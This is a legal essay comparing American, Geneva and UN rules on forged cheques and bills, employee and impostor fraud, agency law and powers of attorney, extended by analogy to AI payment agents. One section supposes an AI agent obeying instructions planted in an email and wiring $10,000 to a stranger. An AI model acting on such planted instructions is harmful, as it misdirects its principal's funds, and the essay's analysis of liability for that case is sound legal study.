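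Two lower courts placed the loss on Glen Burnie because it had been in the better position to stop the fraud, but Maryland's highest court placed it on Loyola. Both the drawer's signature and the endorsement were forged, so the court had to decide which rule applied, and it chose the rule for a forged drawer's signature. When only an endorsement is forged, a real payee is still entitled to the money. In this case no payee was, so nobody had a better claim to the cheques than Glen Burnie. The cheques were also payable to "Cash", so they needed no endorsement.

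Chasanow relied on *Perini*, an earlier federal case about a construction company that signed its cheques with a machine. A thief cashed more than $1 million of stolen Perini cheques with signatures indistinguishable from the sample the paying banks held. The federal court applied the same rule, even though comparing signatures would have revealed nothing.

Finality is therefore the stronger justification today, especially since banks pay most cheques by machine. But the finality argument is hard to limit to forged drawers' signatures. The claims over the carpenter's cheque also upset a series of completed payments, yet the law allows them. Chasanow's point about the missing payee explains part of the difference, since the carpenter still needs to be paid. It does not explain why the shopkeeper, who dealt with the thief in both cases, should bear the loss in only one.

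Legislators have since made an exception for some cheques that the customer never signs, such as those a telephone seller creates with the customer's supposed permission. Under the version of section 3-417 that PocketLaw reprints, anyone who transfers or presents such a cheque on a consumer's account warrants that the consumer authorised it for that amount. If the consumer did not, the paying bank can recover. The exception fits the traditional justification for *Price v Neal*, because a bank has no special advantage when there is no signature to compare.

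### The Geneva rule

Courts in much of the world outside the common-law countries would decide the carpenter's case the other way. In 1930 a conference in Geneva agreed on a uniform law for bills of exchange and promissory notes. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention providing a uniform law for bills of exchange and promissory notes* lists France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Brazil and Russia among its parties. A separate Geneva convention of 1931 deals with cheques, so for this comparison the stolen document is a $10,000 bill of exchange payable to the carpenter's order.

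Three articles of the League of Nations' *Convention Providing a Uniform Law for Bills of Exchange and Promissory Notes* (1930) settle most of the case. Under article 16, a person in possession of a bill counts as its lawful holder if an uninterrupted series of endorsements leads to them. The holder can keep a bill that someone else lost "in any manner whatsoever", unless the holder acquired it in bad faith or with gross negligence. The shopkeeper's bill is payable to the carpenter, and the first endorsement is in the carpenter's name, so the series looks complete. An honest shopkeeper who was not grossly negligent can therefore keep the bill.

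Under Article 7, a forged signature on a bill does not release the people who really signed it. The hotel therefore cannot use the forgery of the carpenter's signature as a reason not to honour its own.

Under Article 40, a payment made when the bill falls due is valid unless the payer commits fraud or is grossly negligent. The payer has to check that the series of endorsements is regular, but not that the signatures are genuine. So the hotel's bank has paid properly, the shopkeeper keeps the money, and the carpenter loses $10,000 unless the thief can repay it.

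A stranger can carry out this check by reading the document. If the thief had endorsed the bill in his own name, the series of endorsements would have had a visible gap, because the first endorsement on a bill payable to the carpenter must be in the carpenter's name. The shopkeeper and the payer should both notice the gap, and neither has to know what the carpenter's handwriting looks like to do so.

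Leaving the back of a bill unsigned protects its owner much less under the Geneva law than in the United States. In the United States, the carpenter keeps ownership because a thief would have to forge the carpenter's signature. Under the Geneva law, the same forgery completes the series of endorsements, so the carpenter can lose ownership of a bill that required a signature almost as easily as one payable to bearer. A better precaution is to ask the hotel to write "not to order" on the bill. Anyone who then takes the bill gets only the rights that an ordinary assignment would transfer, and a thief has no rights to assign.

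### The compromise of 1988

The United Nations (1988) tried to combine the two approaches in a convention on international bills and notes. It excludes cheques and applies only to documents that name the convention in both their heading and their text, so parties must opt in. LegaCarta's *United Nations Convention on International Bills of Exchange and International Promissory Notes* describes a deliberate policy of keeping the rules that common-law and civil-law systems shared, and choosing one rule or a compromise where they conflicted.

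The convention follows the Geneva rule on who can hold a document with a forged endorsement, and comes close to the American rule on who bears the loss. Under article 15, a person can be a holder through an uninterrupted series of endorsements even if one of them is forged. The shopkeeper can therefore enforce the carpenter's $10,000 bill or sell it, and a later buyer who doesn't know of the theft can keep it.

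But article 25 lets the carpenter claim compensation from the forger and from the shopkeeper, who took the bill directly from the forger. The shopkeeper has to pay even if the forgery was impossible to detect, but only up to roughly the amount due on the bill, including interest and expenses. This limit does not apply to the forger.

The article makes an exception for a bank that only collected the money for the thief. The bank is not liable if it did not know of the forgery, acted in good faith and took reasonable care. The same exception protects a payer who paid the forger.

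The shopkeeper probably loses $10,000 under both the American rule and the convention, but fewer payments have to be reversed under the convention. In the United States, the hotel's bank refunds the hotel, the shopkeeper's bank refunds the hotel's bank, and the shopkeeper refunds the shopkeeper's bank. Under the convention, none of these refunds is needed, and the shopkeeper pays the carpenter directly. If the bill had passed through five more honest buyers, none of them would have to do anything.

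The convention has never come into force. It needs ten states to join, and UNCITRAL's *Status* lists five: Gabon, Guinea, Honduras, Liberia and Mexico. Liberia, the most recent, joined in 2005. Canada, Russia and the United States signed but did not ratify. Governments may have disliked the compromise or seen little need for a new law on bills of exchange, but the number of ratifications does not show which.

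### What each rule encourages people to do

The American rule gives the shopkeeper, the only honest person who meets the thief, a reason to ask for identification or to refuse cheques made out to somebody else. Later buyers mainly need to know who is selling to them and whether that person could repay them, because they can pass the loss back if an earlier signature is forged. But an honest buyer can never be sure of keeping the money, and the warranty is worthless if the seller is insolvent.

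The Geneva rule gives the carpenter a reason to lock the van and to warn the payer quickly after a theft, since someone who pays despite a clear warning may be grossly negligent. A buyer needs only to read the endorsements and avoid obviously suspicious deals, so bills can circulate more easily among strangers. But the rule gives the shopkeeper little reason to ask whether the person selling the bill is really the carpenter.

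*Price v Neal* encourages the paying bank to compare signatures when that costs less than the forgeries it would catch. A bank may reasonably check only large cheques and accept some losses on small ones. The same rule gives whoever cashes the cheque less reason to be careful, as Glen Burnie's seven tellers suggest. The convention, like the American rule, puts pressure on the person who meets the thief, and it spares later buyers. On these grounds it is the most attractive of the four, though nobody has tested it in practice.

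Comparative scholars have found the differences hard to justify or remove. In a Durham doctoral thesis, *The risk of the forgery of signatures*, Alsulaimi (1990) calls the allocation of this risk one of the most controversial matters between legal systems and a major obstacle to unifying the law. Alsulaimi looks for the most efficient rule and, for forged endorsements, seems to favour protecting the honest buyer, the payer and the earlier signers. The original owner would then bear the loss, as under the Geneva law, although Alsulaimi also considers a duty of care for anyone told of the theft.

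Dow, in *The Doctrine of Price v. Neal in English and American Forgery Law* (1998), finds it puzzling that English and American law on forgery diverged, especially after 1850, given that the two countries had started from the same cases and had similar economies. Dow also cites a 1995 Federal Reserve survey that put American banks' annual losses from cheque fraud, including forgery, at between $475 million and $875 million.

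Dow did not expect electronic payment to end the problem. Any replacement for a handwritten signature, including a digital one, still has to show that the right person ordered the payment, and Dow predicted that "techno-forgers" would learn to misuse it. Courts would still have to choose between innocent parties. One of the old reasons for their choice was that only the hotel's bank had a sample of the hotel's handwriting. That reason would be weaker with digital signatures, because anyone can check them, and one made with a stolen key will pass everyone's check.

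## When the owner's carelessness or trust shifts the loss

The shopkeeper lost $10,000 on the carpenter's stolen cheque because the shopkeeper had dealt with the thief and neither the carpenter nor the hotel had made the forgery easier. Often, though, someone has made the forgery easier by leaving cheques unsecured or trusting a dishonest bookkeeper. Sections 3-404 to 3-406 of the Uniform Commercial Code can then shift some or all of the loss to that person.

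### The stamp in the unlocked drawer

Section 3-406 deals with carelessness. In an example from the official comments that the D.C. Council publishes, an employer signs cheques with a rubber stamp and keeps it in an unlocked desk drawer with blank cheques. Someone uses both to write cheques on the employer's account. Normally the bank would have to refund the employer, who never ordered the payments. But if a court finds that the employer was careless and that this substantially contributed to the forgery, the employer cannot rely on the forgery to get a refund from a bank that paid in good faith.

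The same rule covers a company that types a cheque for "ten" dollars and leaves enough space for the payee to add "thousand". It also covers an insurer that owes money to Sarah Smith in Alabama and posts the cheque to a different Sarah Smith in Illinois. The drafters reason that people who issue such documents set them "afloat upon a sea of strangers" and therefore owe care to later holders they have never met.

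The carelessness must have helped the forger, but it need not have directly caused the loss. The textbook chapter *Chapter 25 Liability and Discharge* describes a company that gave an independent logger, Albers, pads of blank delivery slips. Albers invented deliveries, collected the company's cheques to the timber owners and forged their endorsements. The slips had no serial numbers, and the company routinely let hauliers carry cheques to other people. The court thought that each lapse alone might not have been enough, but that together they were.

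In another case in the chapter, an insurer sent its policyholders a cheque payable jointly to them and their mortgage lender, and the policyholders forged the lender's endorsement. The insurer's mistake was failing to tell the lender about the cheque, a step an expert described as standard practice for a loss of that size. The court saw nothing careless in sending the cheque to the policyholders.

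The rule does not apply without such a link to the forgery. In a Tennessee case, someone who owed money to a mortgage company gave three cheques to its branch manager, who forged the company's endorsement and kept the money. The trial court put 80 percent of the loss on the writer of the cheques and 20 percent on the bank that took them. The state's Supreme Court rejected this split because the bank had not shown that any carelessness by the writer substantially contributed to the forgeries.

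The Code of Virginia's *Negligence contributing to forged signature or alteration of instrument* requires a bank that relies on the rule to prove that its opponent was careless. If the opponent then proves that the bank was careless too, the court divides the loss between them.

### The janitor and the bookkeeper

Under section 3-405, which applies to employees, an employer can bear the loss without having been careless. The official comments, in the D.C. Council's edition, compare a janitor with a bookkeeper. The janitor steals a large cheque payable to the employer from an office desk, forges the employer's endorsement and obtains the money. The employer can recover the money from the banks unless they prove under section 3-406 that leaving the cheque on the desk was careless.

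The bookkeeper's job includes recording incoming cheques. If the bookkeeper steals one and forges the same endorsement, the law treats the endorsement as the employer's own. Neither bank has to compensate the employer, provided both acted in good faith and took ordinary care.

The difference is that the employer gave the bookkeeper "responsibility" for cheques. The Nebraska Legislature's *Employer's responsibility for fraudulent indorsement by employee* defines this as authority to do things such as sign, process or prepare cheques, or decide where they go. Access to cheques in storage or in the post is not enough. The definition of "employee" includes independent contractors and their staff. Heilizer (2017), in *While banks many times on the hook in check fraud cases*, describes courts reading the section broadly. One New Jersey court applied it to an employee who took donation cheques to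 the bank only very rarely, when the usual person was away.

An employee can have responsibility even if their job doesn't involve handling cheques. In another of the drafters' examples, a company's computer stores its suppliers' addresses and prints its cheques. A data-entry clerk replaces a supplier's address with the clerk's own. The computer prints a cheque for a genuine debt, and the company posts it to the clerk, who endorses it in the supplier's name and deposits it in an account opened under that name. The endorsement counts as the supplier's, so the company's bank can charge the company's account. The bank that took the cheque has therefore broken no warranty, and the chain of claims back towards the thief never starts.

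Before the 1990 revision of Article 3, when an employee forged the employer's own endorsement, the employer bore the loss only if someone proved it had been negligent. The drafters removed that requirement because they thought employers were far better placed than banks to prevent such fraud. An employer chooses and supervises its staff and can set up other safeguards. It can also buy a fidelity bond, which is insurance against dishonest employees.

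The section covers only forged endorsements. If a treasurer with authority to sign company cheques writes one to himself, nothing on it is false, and the company is bound because it gave him that authority. If an employee whose job is to stamp the company's endorsement on cheques stamps one and then steals it, the endorsement is also genuine. The company's ability to recover from the bank that took the cheque depends on whether the bank had notice of the employee's breach of duty.

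### Impostors and invented suppliers

Under section 3-404, a person tricked into writing a cheque usually bears the loss. The Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Impostors; fictitious payees* covers an impostor who pretends to be Smith, or to act for Smith's company, and persuades someone to hand over a cheque payable to Smith or the company. An endorsement in the payee's name is then effective, so a bank that pays in good faith can charge the writer's account.

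The section also applies to cheques made out to people who do not exist or whom nobody intends to pay. A dishonest treasurer might write a cheque to an invented supplier, or to a real one that is owed nothing, and then endorse it in the supplier's name. The company bears the loss because it was in the best position to prevent the fraud.

In the drafters' examples of outside thieves, who bears the loss depends on the company's contract with its bank. The comments to this section, which the D.C. Council also reprints, describe a thief who gets into the computer that controls a company's cheque-writing machine and prints a cheque to an invented supplier. The company bears the loss because it had agreed that its bank could charge it for any cheque from the machine, authorised or not. If the thief instead steals blank cheques and forges the president's signature, the bank that pays bears the loss,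 provided the company had no such agreement and was not careless.

In the recent case *Thomas v. Corbyn*, a California appeal court applied the impostor rule to an electronic payment. Wernick (2025), in *Risk Allocation in Fraudulent Funds Transfers to Cybercriminals*, reports that a criminal sent emails that appeared to come from the claimant's lawyer, and the defendants wired a $475,000 settlement to the criminal. The court held that the defendants still had to pay the claimant. According to the American law firm Horvitz & Levy, the new instructions changed the payee's name and switched from a cheque to a wire transfer, and the telephone number in the email did not work. The claimant received no false emails until after the payment and bore no share of the loss.

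### Dividing a $10,000 loss

Under the older law, one side often bore the whole loss. In *New Jersey Steel Corporation v. Rupert Warburton*, decided by the New Jersey Supreme Court in 1995, a computer consultant took blank cheques from a client's computer room and forged fourteen of them, for a total of $571,931.90. The client had failed to check its bank statements, and the bank's tellers had ignored its rules on endorsements and large cheques. Because the bank had been careless, it could not use the client's carelessness as a defence, and the court made it bear all of the loss still in dispute.

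The 1990 revision replaced this with comparative fault, which divides a loss by how much each side's carelessness contributed to it. Suppose the clerk who changed the supplier's address diverts a $10,000 cheque payable to a well-known national corporation. The clerk opens an account in the corporation's name, claiming to manage a new office, and the bank asks for no evidence. A few days later the clerk deposits the cheque and, once it has cleared, wires the money abroad. The drafters use similar facts as an example of when a court could find a bank careless. If the court attributes 60 percent of the loss to the bank's carelessness, the employer recovers $6,000 and bears the other $4,000. If the bank took ordinary care, the employer bears the full $10,000, however well it supervised the clerk.

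*Victory Clothing v. Wachovia* (2006), a Pennsylvania trial court decision reprinted in the textbook chapter *23.4 Cases*, shows how a judge divided the loss. Jeanette Lunny had kept Victory's books for more than twenty years. Between August 2001 and May 2003 she prepared about 200 cheques, totalling $188,273, to real suppliers such as Adidas for money that Victory did not owe. She forged the owner's signature on the front and the supplier's endorsement on the back, then deposited the cheques in her personal account at Wachovia.

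Courts had previously treated such double forgeries as cases of a forged drawer's signature and put the loss on the bank that paid. Judge Abramson instead applied comparative fault to Wachovia, the bank that took the deposits. Under Wachovia's own rules, cheques payable to a business could be deposited only in an account in that business's name. The first cheque clearly payable to a business was dated 17 December 2001. The judge found that the fraud would have been discovered if one teller had followed the rule then, but Wachovia accepted another 176 cheques.

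Victory had been careless too. Its owner received copies of the cheques every month and missed both his own forged signature and Lunny's name or account number on the back. Nobody else at Victory reviewed her work or matched the cheques to invoices, and the quarterly reviews by an outside accounting firm were not designed to detect fraud. Abramson put 70 percent of the loss on Wachovia, an award of $131,791.10, and left the other 30 percent, $56,481.90, with Victory's side. The opinion lists the facts behind these percentages but gives no formula, so another judge could reasonably have put 60 or 80 percent on Wachovia.

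In *Banks and Their Customers under the Revisions to Uniform Commercial Code*, Ellis and Dow (1991) argued that the revision would make customers much more likely to bear losses from forged drawers' signatures, and urged states not to adopt it. By 2010 every state except New York had adopted it. The definition of ordinary care partly supports their concern. As Heilizer explains, a bank that uses a proper automated system for processing cheques need not examine each one, so its failure to notice a forgery may not count as carelessness.

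### An AI agent with the company's credentials

The drafters did not write these rules for AI agents, so applying them to one is an argument by analogy and not existing law.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent choose suppliers and enter their bank details in its payment system. The AI agent resembles the clerk who controlled the suppliers' addresses, and the drafters' reasons for section 3-405 largely apply. The company decides which AI agent to use, what it may spend and when a person must approve a payment. It can also review the results and perhaps insure against mistakes. On this view, if the AI agent enters a false account number, the company should bear the loss, even without proof that it chose or supervised the AI agent badly. An AI agent that can read invoices but cannot affect payments is more like the janitor.

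When an AI agent uses its own genuine credentials to place an unwanted order, there is no forgery. The agent resembles the treasurer who signed a cheque to himself, and the law of agency, including its rules on apparent authority, is the closer comparison.

An employer can try to recover the money from a dishonest clerk, but courts cannot order software to pay damages, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* points out. A company whose AI agent caused the loss would have to claim against the developer or some other firm.

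The comparison also weakens further down a delegation chain. If AI agent A hires AI agent B from another firm, that firm looks like an independent contractor, which section 3-405 covers. But B may bring in AI agent C, which the company did not choose and cannot supervise. The drafters' reasoning supports making the firm that runs B bear the loss from C's mistakes, because that firm is better placed to prevent them.

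The New Jersey case also suggests that good supervision requires a check that the person being supervised doesn't run. The consultant escaped detection partly because he had persuaded his client to replace its manual review of cheques with a computerised one that he ran himself. A company takes a similar risk when it lets an AI agent reconcile purchases that the agent made.

### A stolen token

The signature stamp is the closest comparison for a token stolen from a company's storage. A token left unencrypted in a folder that hundreds of people can open is much like a stamp in an unlocked drawer. A seller who shipped goods to the thief could argue that the company's carelessness made the fraud possible. If the thief got the token even though the company had protected it well, the seller would bear the loss.

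Under this rule the seller would have to prove the company's carelessness, and most of the evidence would be inside the company's systems. A bank or payment provider can avoid this problem with a contract in which the company agrees to pay for anything that arrives with its credentials, as in the cheque-writing machine example. But a seller at the end of a delegation chain usually has no contract with the company.

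### An AI agent that follows a stranger's instructions

Now suppose an AI agent authorized to pay invoices reads an email with planted instructions saying that a supplier has changed banks. The agent sends $10,000 to the stranger who wrote them. It is not a dishonest employee, since it is not trying to steal and has no arrangement with the stranger. The stranger is not quite like the thief with the stamp either, because the stranger never had the company's credentials.

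If a court treated the AI agent as an entrusted employee, the company would bear the $10,000 loss even without proof that it was careless. The impostor rule would give the same result, with the AI agent in the position of the defendants who wired the settlement. But if the court treated the stranger as an outsider misusing the company's signature, the bank would bear the loss unless it could prove that the company was careless or had agreed to take the risk. The choice matters most when everyone took reasonable care, which may be common if careful companies can still fall victim to planted instructions.

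What counts as reasonable care is also unclear. Oxford Law Blogs points out that legal ideas such as deception and gross negligence assume human behaviour. A human clerk would probably ignore an order hidden in the white space of an email, so an AI agent that obeyed it was careless by a human standard, though it might have performed normally compared with other AI agents.

For a business, the employee and impostor rules seem to fit better. Section 3-405 is based on the employer's control over the work, and a business controls what its AI agent reads and what it can pay without approval. This argument is much weaker for a consumer who uses a shopping assistant on a phone, because the consumer has little control over how the assistant works.

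Digital Transactions, a payments trade publication, reports that there is no established way to divide such a loss among the customer, the AI agent's provider and the bank. Comparative fault is one possible compromise, but sections 3-404 and 3-405 let the person who bears the loss recover only from someone who carelessly took or paid the cheque. A similar rule for AI agents would reach the bank but not the provider, even if the provider could have prevented the attack at the lowest cost.

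## Who is bound when a legal agent uses another

When an AI agent uses its own genuine credentials to order the wrong paper, whether the company has to pay depends on the law of agency, which governs people and firms that act for others. The rules on forgery do not cover such an order.

American courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law. Under its definitions, only someone who can hold rights and owe obligations can be a legal agent. In the $1,500 purchase, the firms that run AI agents B and C could be legal agents, but the software itself could not.

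### What the principal authorised

A legal agent has actual authority to do what the principal asks and what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an employer who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had authority to choose the most expensive service, because the job was urgent and the employer had not said how to do it. The employer would have to repay the $150.

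The assistant must actually have believed that the employer would consent, and the belief must have been reasonable. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) calls the question of whether an AI agent believed anything challenging and controversial. A court could avoid that question by asking only what a careful human buyer would have understood from the same instructions. If such a buyer would have checked which sizes the company's printers take, buying paper that fits none of them would be unauthorized.

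### What the principal led others to believe

A seller usually can't see what a principal told its legal agent in private, so the law also recognises apparent authority. A principal has to honour a deal if the seller reasonably believed that someone had authority to make it, and the belief came from something the principal said or did. Suppose a company dismisses its purchasing manager without telling anyone, and the manager then places another order with a supplier who has filled the manager's orders for years. If the supplier fills it, the company has to pay, because it presented the manager as its buyer and never told the supplier otherwise. The supplier does not have to prove that the company was careless.

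The manager's own claims cannot create apparent authority. If they could, anyone with a home-made business card could run up debts for any company.

This limit matters in a delegation chain, where most of what the seller hears about the company comes from C. C's statement that it acts for the company has no legal effect by itself. A genuine mandate signed by the company does, because it is the company's own statement. If the mandate allows AI agents further down the chain to spend $1,500, a seller who reads it can probably rely on that figure, even if the company privately told A to stop at $1,000. The seller could not rely on it for a $2,200 order. If somebody forged the grant from B to C, the company has usually done nothing to suggest that C may act for it, and so owes nothing.

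### Approving a deal afterwards

A company can also adopt, or "ratify", a deal that nobody had authority to make. This has the same effect as if the authority had existed from the start. A company can ratify a deal through its conduct. If C orders $2,200 of paper against a $1,500 limit, and the company knows this but uses the paper, the company owes $2,200. It cannot approve $1,500 of the order and reject the rest. The company can no longer ratify the deal once the seller has withdrawn from it.

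A company normally ratifies an order only if it knows the important facts, and this requirement is hard to apply when the process is automated. One program may log the delivery and another may pay the invoice before any employee notices that the order was over the limit. The company could argue that no employee knew enough to ratify the order. The seller could reply that the company accepted the risk of not knowing when it set its systems to pay without review.

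### Appointing a sub-agent

A principal chooses a legal agent for its skill or honesty, so the agent generally may not hand the job to somebody else. Kolt gives two exceptions, both from the Restatement. A legal agent may appoint a sub-agent if it reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the principal consents. It may also appoint one in an emergency, when it cannot reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests. The emergency exception would seldom help in a chain of AI agents, since software can usually send the principal a message within seconds.

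The main question is therefore consent, which does not have to be in writing. Someone who hires a freight broker expects the broker to use hauliers. It is less obvious whether a company that lets A hire B also expects B to hire C. This might depend on the published terms of the firm behind B, or on what the company's mandate allows A to agree to.

If the company consented, the firm that runs C can bind the company within the authority that firm received. The firm that runs B must then answer to the company for what C's firm does, including its mistakes. If the company did not consent, C's order doesn't bind it unless there was apparent authority or the company ratified the order.

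### Claiming authority that isn't there

When the company does not have to pay, the seller may still have a claim against whoever placed the order. Someone who makes a contract for another person implicitly promises that they have the power to do so. If they lack that power, they owe the seller what it would have gained from the deal.

Suppose the firm that runs C orders $1,500 of paper in the company's name without authority, and the paper cost the seller $1,100. If the seller finds out before shipping, it can claim its lost profit of $400 from C's firm. If it has shipped the paper and can't get it back, it can claim the full $1,500. C's firm is liable even if it honestly and carefully relied on a forged grant from B, just as the shopkeeper was liable on the carpenter's cheque. The seller has no claim against C's firm if it knew the authority was missing, if the company ratifies the deal,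 or if C's firm warned that it made no promise about its authority. The law doesn't allow anyone to disclaim the equivalent promise on a cheque in this way.

The seller has a different claim if C never says whom it is buying for. Desai and Riedl explain that a seller who doesn't know the principal's identity cannot judge whether the principal will pay, so the law treats the legal agent as a party to the contract too. This could matter often, because A2A, the standard that AI agents use to pass tasks to one another, has no set place to say who is asking. A firm whose AI agent shops without naming the firm's customer may itself be bound as the buyer.

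### Passing on a duty

Authority to act for someone differs from a duty to do something for them. A person who owes a duty can usually let someone else perform it, unless the work depends on personal skill, as painting a portrait does. But the person who made the promise still owes the duty. If a roofer promises to repair a roof by Friday and hands the job to a subcontractor who never turns up, the homeowner can still sue the roofer.

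The roofer is released only if the homeowner agrees to accept the subcontractor as the debtor instead, which lawyers call a novation. Letting the subcontractor onto the roof is not enough, since the homeowner may be agreeing only to who does the work. Without this rule, a debtor in trouble could escape its debts by transferring them to a company with no money.

In the same way, a firm that promises to deliver paper through its AI agent still owes the paper after the agent passes the task to another firm's agent. The customer could agree in advance to hold only that other firm responsible, perhaps in terms of service that few people read. Similarly, an endorser who passes on the right to payment under a negotiable document usually remains liable if the payment never comes.

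### Powers of attorney

The closest paper precedent for an AI agent's mandate is a power of attorney, a document in which a principal authorises someone to act for them and says what that person may do. The holder shows it to a bank or a buyer who may never have met the principal. Modern statutes on powers of attorney were written mainly with families and old age in mind, so applying their rules to software is an analogy.

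Banks often refused to accept powers of attorney for fear of fraud. In a 2002 national survey, 63 percent of respondents reported occasional difficulty getting a power accepted, and 17 percent frequent difficulty. A power that nobody accepts is useless to someone who has become too ill to manage their own money. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law from 2006 that many US states have adopted, therefore protects people who accept one and penalises some who refuse.

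Section 119 protects people who accept a power, but only if it is "acknowledged", meaning that a notary or similar official has purportedly verified it. They must act in good faith, which here means honestly, and must not actually know that the signature is false, that the power is invalid or has ended, or that the holder is exceeding it. They can then treat the document as genuine without investigating, even if someone forged the principal's signature. They may also ask the holder to certify the facts under penalty of perjury and request a lawyer's opinion.

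Section 119 is more generous to the person relying on the document than the law of cheques, where having reason to know of a problem is enough to lose protection and someone whose signature was forged generally owes nothing. Under section 119, a person who never signed anything can bear the loss. The notary is supposed to make this unlikely, but the word "purportedly" means that a convincing fake of the notary's certificate is enough for the protection to apply.

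Section 120 limits refusals. Under its broader version, someone who receives an acknowledged power has seven business days to accept it or ask for a certification, a translation or a legal opinion. They then have five business days after receiving what they asked for to accept the power. They may not insist on their own form. They can refuse if, among other reasons, they honestly believe that the power is invalid or that the holder lacks authority, or if they would have been free to refuse the principal too. Someone who refuses without a permitted reason faces a court order to accept the power and has to pay reasonable legal fees for the case that established its validity or forced its acceptance. States can choose a narrower version that covers only powers written on the official statutory form.

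The Act is also more lenient than the Restatement toward those who delegate. The holder of a power can pass on its authority only if the document expressly allows this, but a holder who chooses and monitors the substitute with care is not liable for the substitute's mistakes. If the firm that runs C wastes $1,500, the firm that runs B would owe the company that sum under the Restatement, but would owe nothing under the Act if it had chosen and monitored C's firm with care.

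### The borrowed signature page

Virginia changed the wording of section 119, and much depended on that wording in a recent case, *Robert K. Harwood, L.C. v. Juan Carlos Aranibar Chinchilla, et al* (Judge Ortiz, 2025). A couple in Bolivia owned two neighbouring houses in Fairfax County. In 2016 they signed a power of attorney for each house before a notary, letting a brother-in-law, Carlos Camacho, rent out and manage the properties. Camacho later wrote a new first page for one house's document that also let him borrow against that house, and attached the notarised signature page from the other house's document.

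In 2020 the lender Harwood relied on this power of attorney to lend $750,000, mostly to replace an earlier loan that Camacho had obtained in the same way. Harwood's lawyer examined the document and found nothing unusual. Camacho also certified before a notary that it was valid. The couple learned of the fraud in November 2021, when Camacho emailed them an apology.

Virginia's court of appeals held that the couple did not owe the loan. Virginia's traditional rule is that "One who deals with an agent does so at his own peril". Harwood could not rely on apparent authority either, because Virginia doesn't apply it to powers of attorney. The only remaining basis was the Code of Virginia's *Acceptance of and reliance upon acknowledged power of attorney*, which omits the word "purportedly", so a notary must actually have verified the document. The notary had verified the signatures, but on a different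 power of attorney. The statute also gives no protection if the principal's signature is forged. The trial judge had relied on that exception, but Ortiz did not need to decide whether a genuine signature moved to another document counts as a forgery.

The couple still lost the $148,759 they had paid to keep the house after Harwood threatened to foreclose. They knew about the fraud when they paid, so the court treated the payments as voluntary and refused to order Harwood to return them.

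Harwood would probably have won under the uniform wording, which the West Virginia Code's *Acceptance of and reliance upon acknowledged power of attorney* retains. The Code of Virginia's *Liability for refusal to accept acknowledged power of attorney* gives lenders seven business days to accept a power of attorney or ask for more evidence, but accepting a skilful fake can now cost them the whole loan. Woods Rogers' *When Good Faith Is Not Enough*, a law firm alert, reports that Harwood has appealed to the state's supreme court. The Virginia General Assembly's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act; acknowledged power of attorney, definition* (2026), a bill to restore "purportedly", was held over in March for the next session.

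A digital signature would have defeated Camacho's trick, because the signature check fails if anyone replaces a page. It would not have helped if Camacho had obtained the couple's secret key. A legislature would then have to decide whether to protect the owner who signed nothing or the lender who checked everything it could, a question on which Virginia and West Virginia differ.

### Contracts between AI agents

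Powers of attorney usually involve one holder and one principal. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose rules for longer chains, based on contracts between neighbours. If A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and C's work causes A a loss, A holds B liable under their contract, even if C was at fault. B then seeks recourse from C under theirs. B must verify C's work before handing over its own results, and it gives A a signed record of that check. A therefore checks B's own work and whether B checked C's.

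This resembles the rule on sub-agents and the rule that a duty stays with whoever promised to perform it. But it only determines how the firms in the chain divide a loss among themselves. Whether the seller can make the company pay for C's order still depends on authority.

Tomašev and colleagues worry that in a long chain nobody will end up responsible, because a user cannot reasonably inspect AI agents several steps away. They suggest "liability firebreaks", points fixed in advance by contract where an AI agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Irreversible tasks, such as financial trades, would need stricter firebreaks than drafting an email.

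Under the second option, if a manager at the company approves C's exact order, the company has authorised it and will probably have to pay, however little the manager understood. Tomašev and colleagues recognise the danger of putting people into a chain merely to absorb liability. They also warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without thinking, so they would let routine tasks run and ask for approval only when a task is uncertain or important.

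### When B cannot pay

A firm's promise to cover every loss is worth only what the firm can pay. Suppose C's mistake costs the company $1,500, and the firm that runs B is bankrupt and pays its creditors ten cents on the dollar. The company receives $150. B's firm may have its own claim against the firm that runs C, but in a bankruptcy that claim benefits all of B's creditors. If the trustee collects $1,500 from C's firm, most of it will go to creditors who had nothing to do with the purchase.

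Direct claims work better here. With the carpenter's cheque, the hotel's bank could skip the shopkeeper's bank and claim from the shopkeeper. Agency law may offer something similar, because a properly appointed sub-agent owes duties to the principal as well as to the firm that appointed it. The company might therefore have a claim against C's firm, although the two never made a contract.

Another answer, proposed by Tomašev and colleagues, is to require B to place a financial stake in escrow before starting work. If B put up $1,500, the company could be paid even after B's firm had failed. But under their procedure a task counts as successful unless the customer challenges it within a set period and posts a matching bond. A mistake found after that period damages B's reputation but brings the customer no money, so a company that opens the boxes a month later and finds the wrong size of paper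 could get nothing. Stakes are also expensive, since B's firm might have to lock up $1,500 to earn a $30 fee.

The framework is less clear about an AI agent with no firm behind it. It describes AI agents as assuming liability, but software cannot owe money. If B is a copy of the software that A started to help with its work, there is no second firm and no second contract, so the company would have nobody new to sue. If B is an independent program whose operator nobody can find, nobody can enforce its promise to cover losses, and the only money available would be a stake already in escrow. In both cases the firebreak's other option, stopping to ask the principal, still works because it does not depend on B having assets.

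### Tool or legal agent?

Scholars disagree about whether agency law suits AI agents. Some want to adapt it. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, for instance, argue that the law should ascribe intentions to AI programs and judge them by objective standards, so that the people who use them cannot escape liability by arguing that software has no intentions.

Kolt finds agency law useful for spotting problems, such as an AI agent that has more information than its user or one that serves its developer's interests, but the usual remedies are hard to apply to AI agents. A human legal agent can lose a commission or face a lawsuit, but financial losses need not deter software. Monitoring is also hard when an AI agent works at great speed and nobody can interpret its decisions. These are good reasons to doubt that legal threats will discipline the software. They are weaker reasons to doubt that legal threats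 will influence the firms behind it, which care about money and can change how their AI agents work.

Desai and Riedl would rely more on software design. They treat agency law as a list of harms and look for technical ways to avoid them. Online sellers already control which requests their systems accept, so an AI agent can't complete a purchase without the seller's cooperation. A seller's system could require every AI agent to identify its principal and state its spending limit. A human legal agent might conceal either fact and face the consequences later. Desai and Riedl also fault Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and neglecting the outsiders who deal with their agents.

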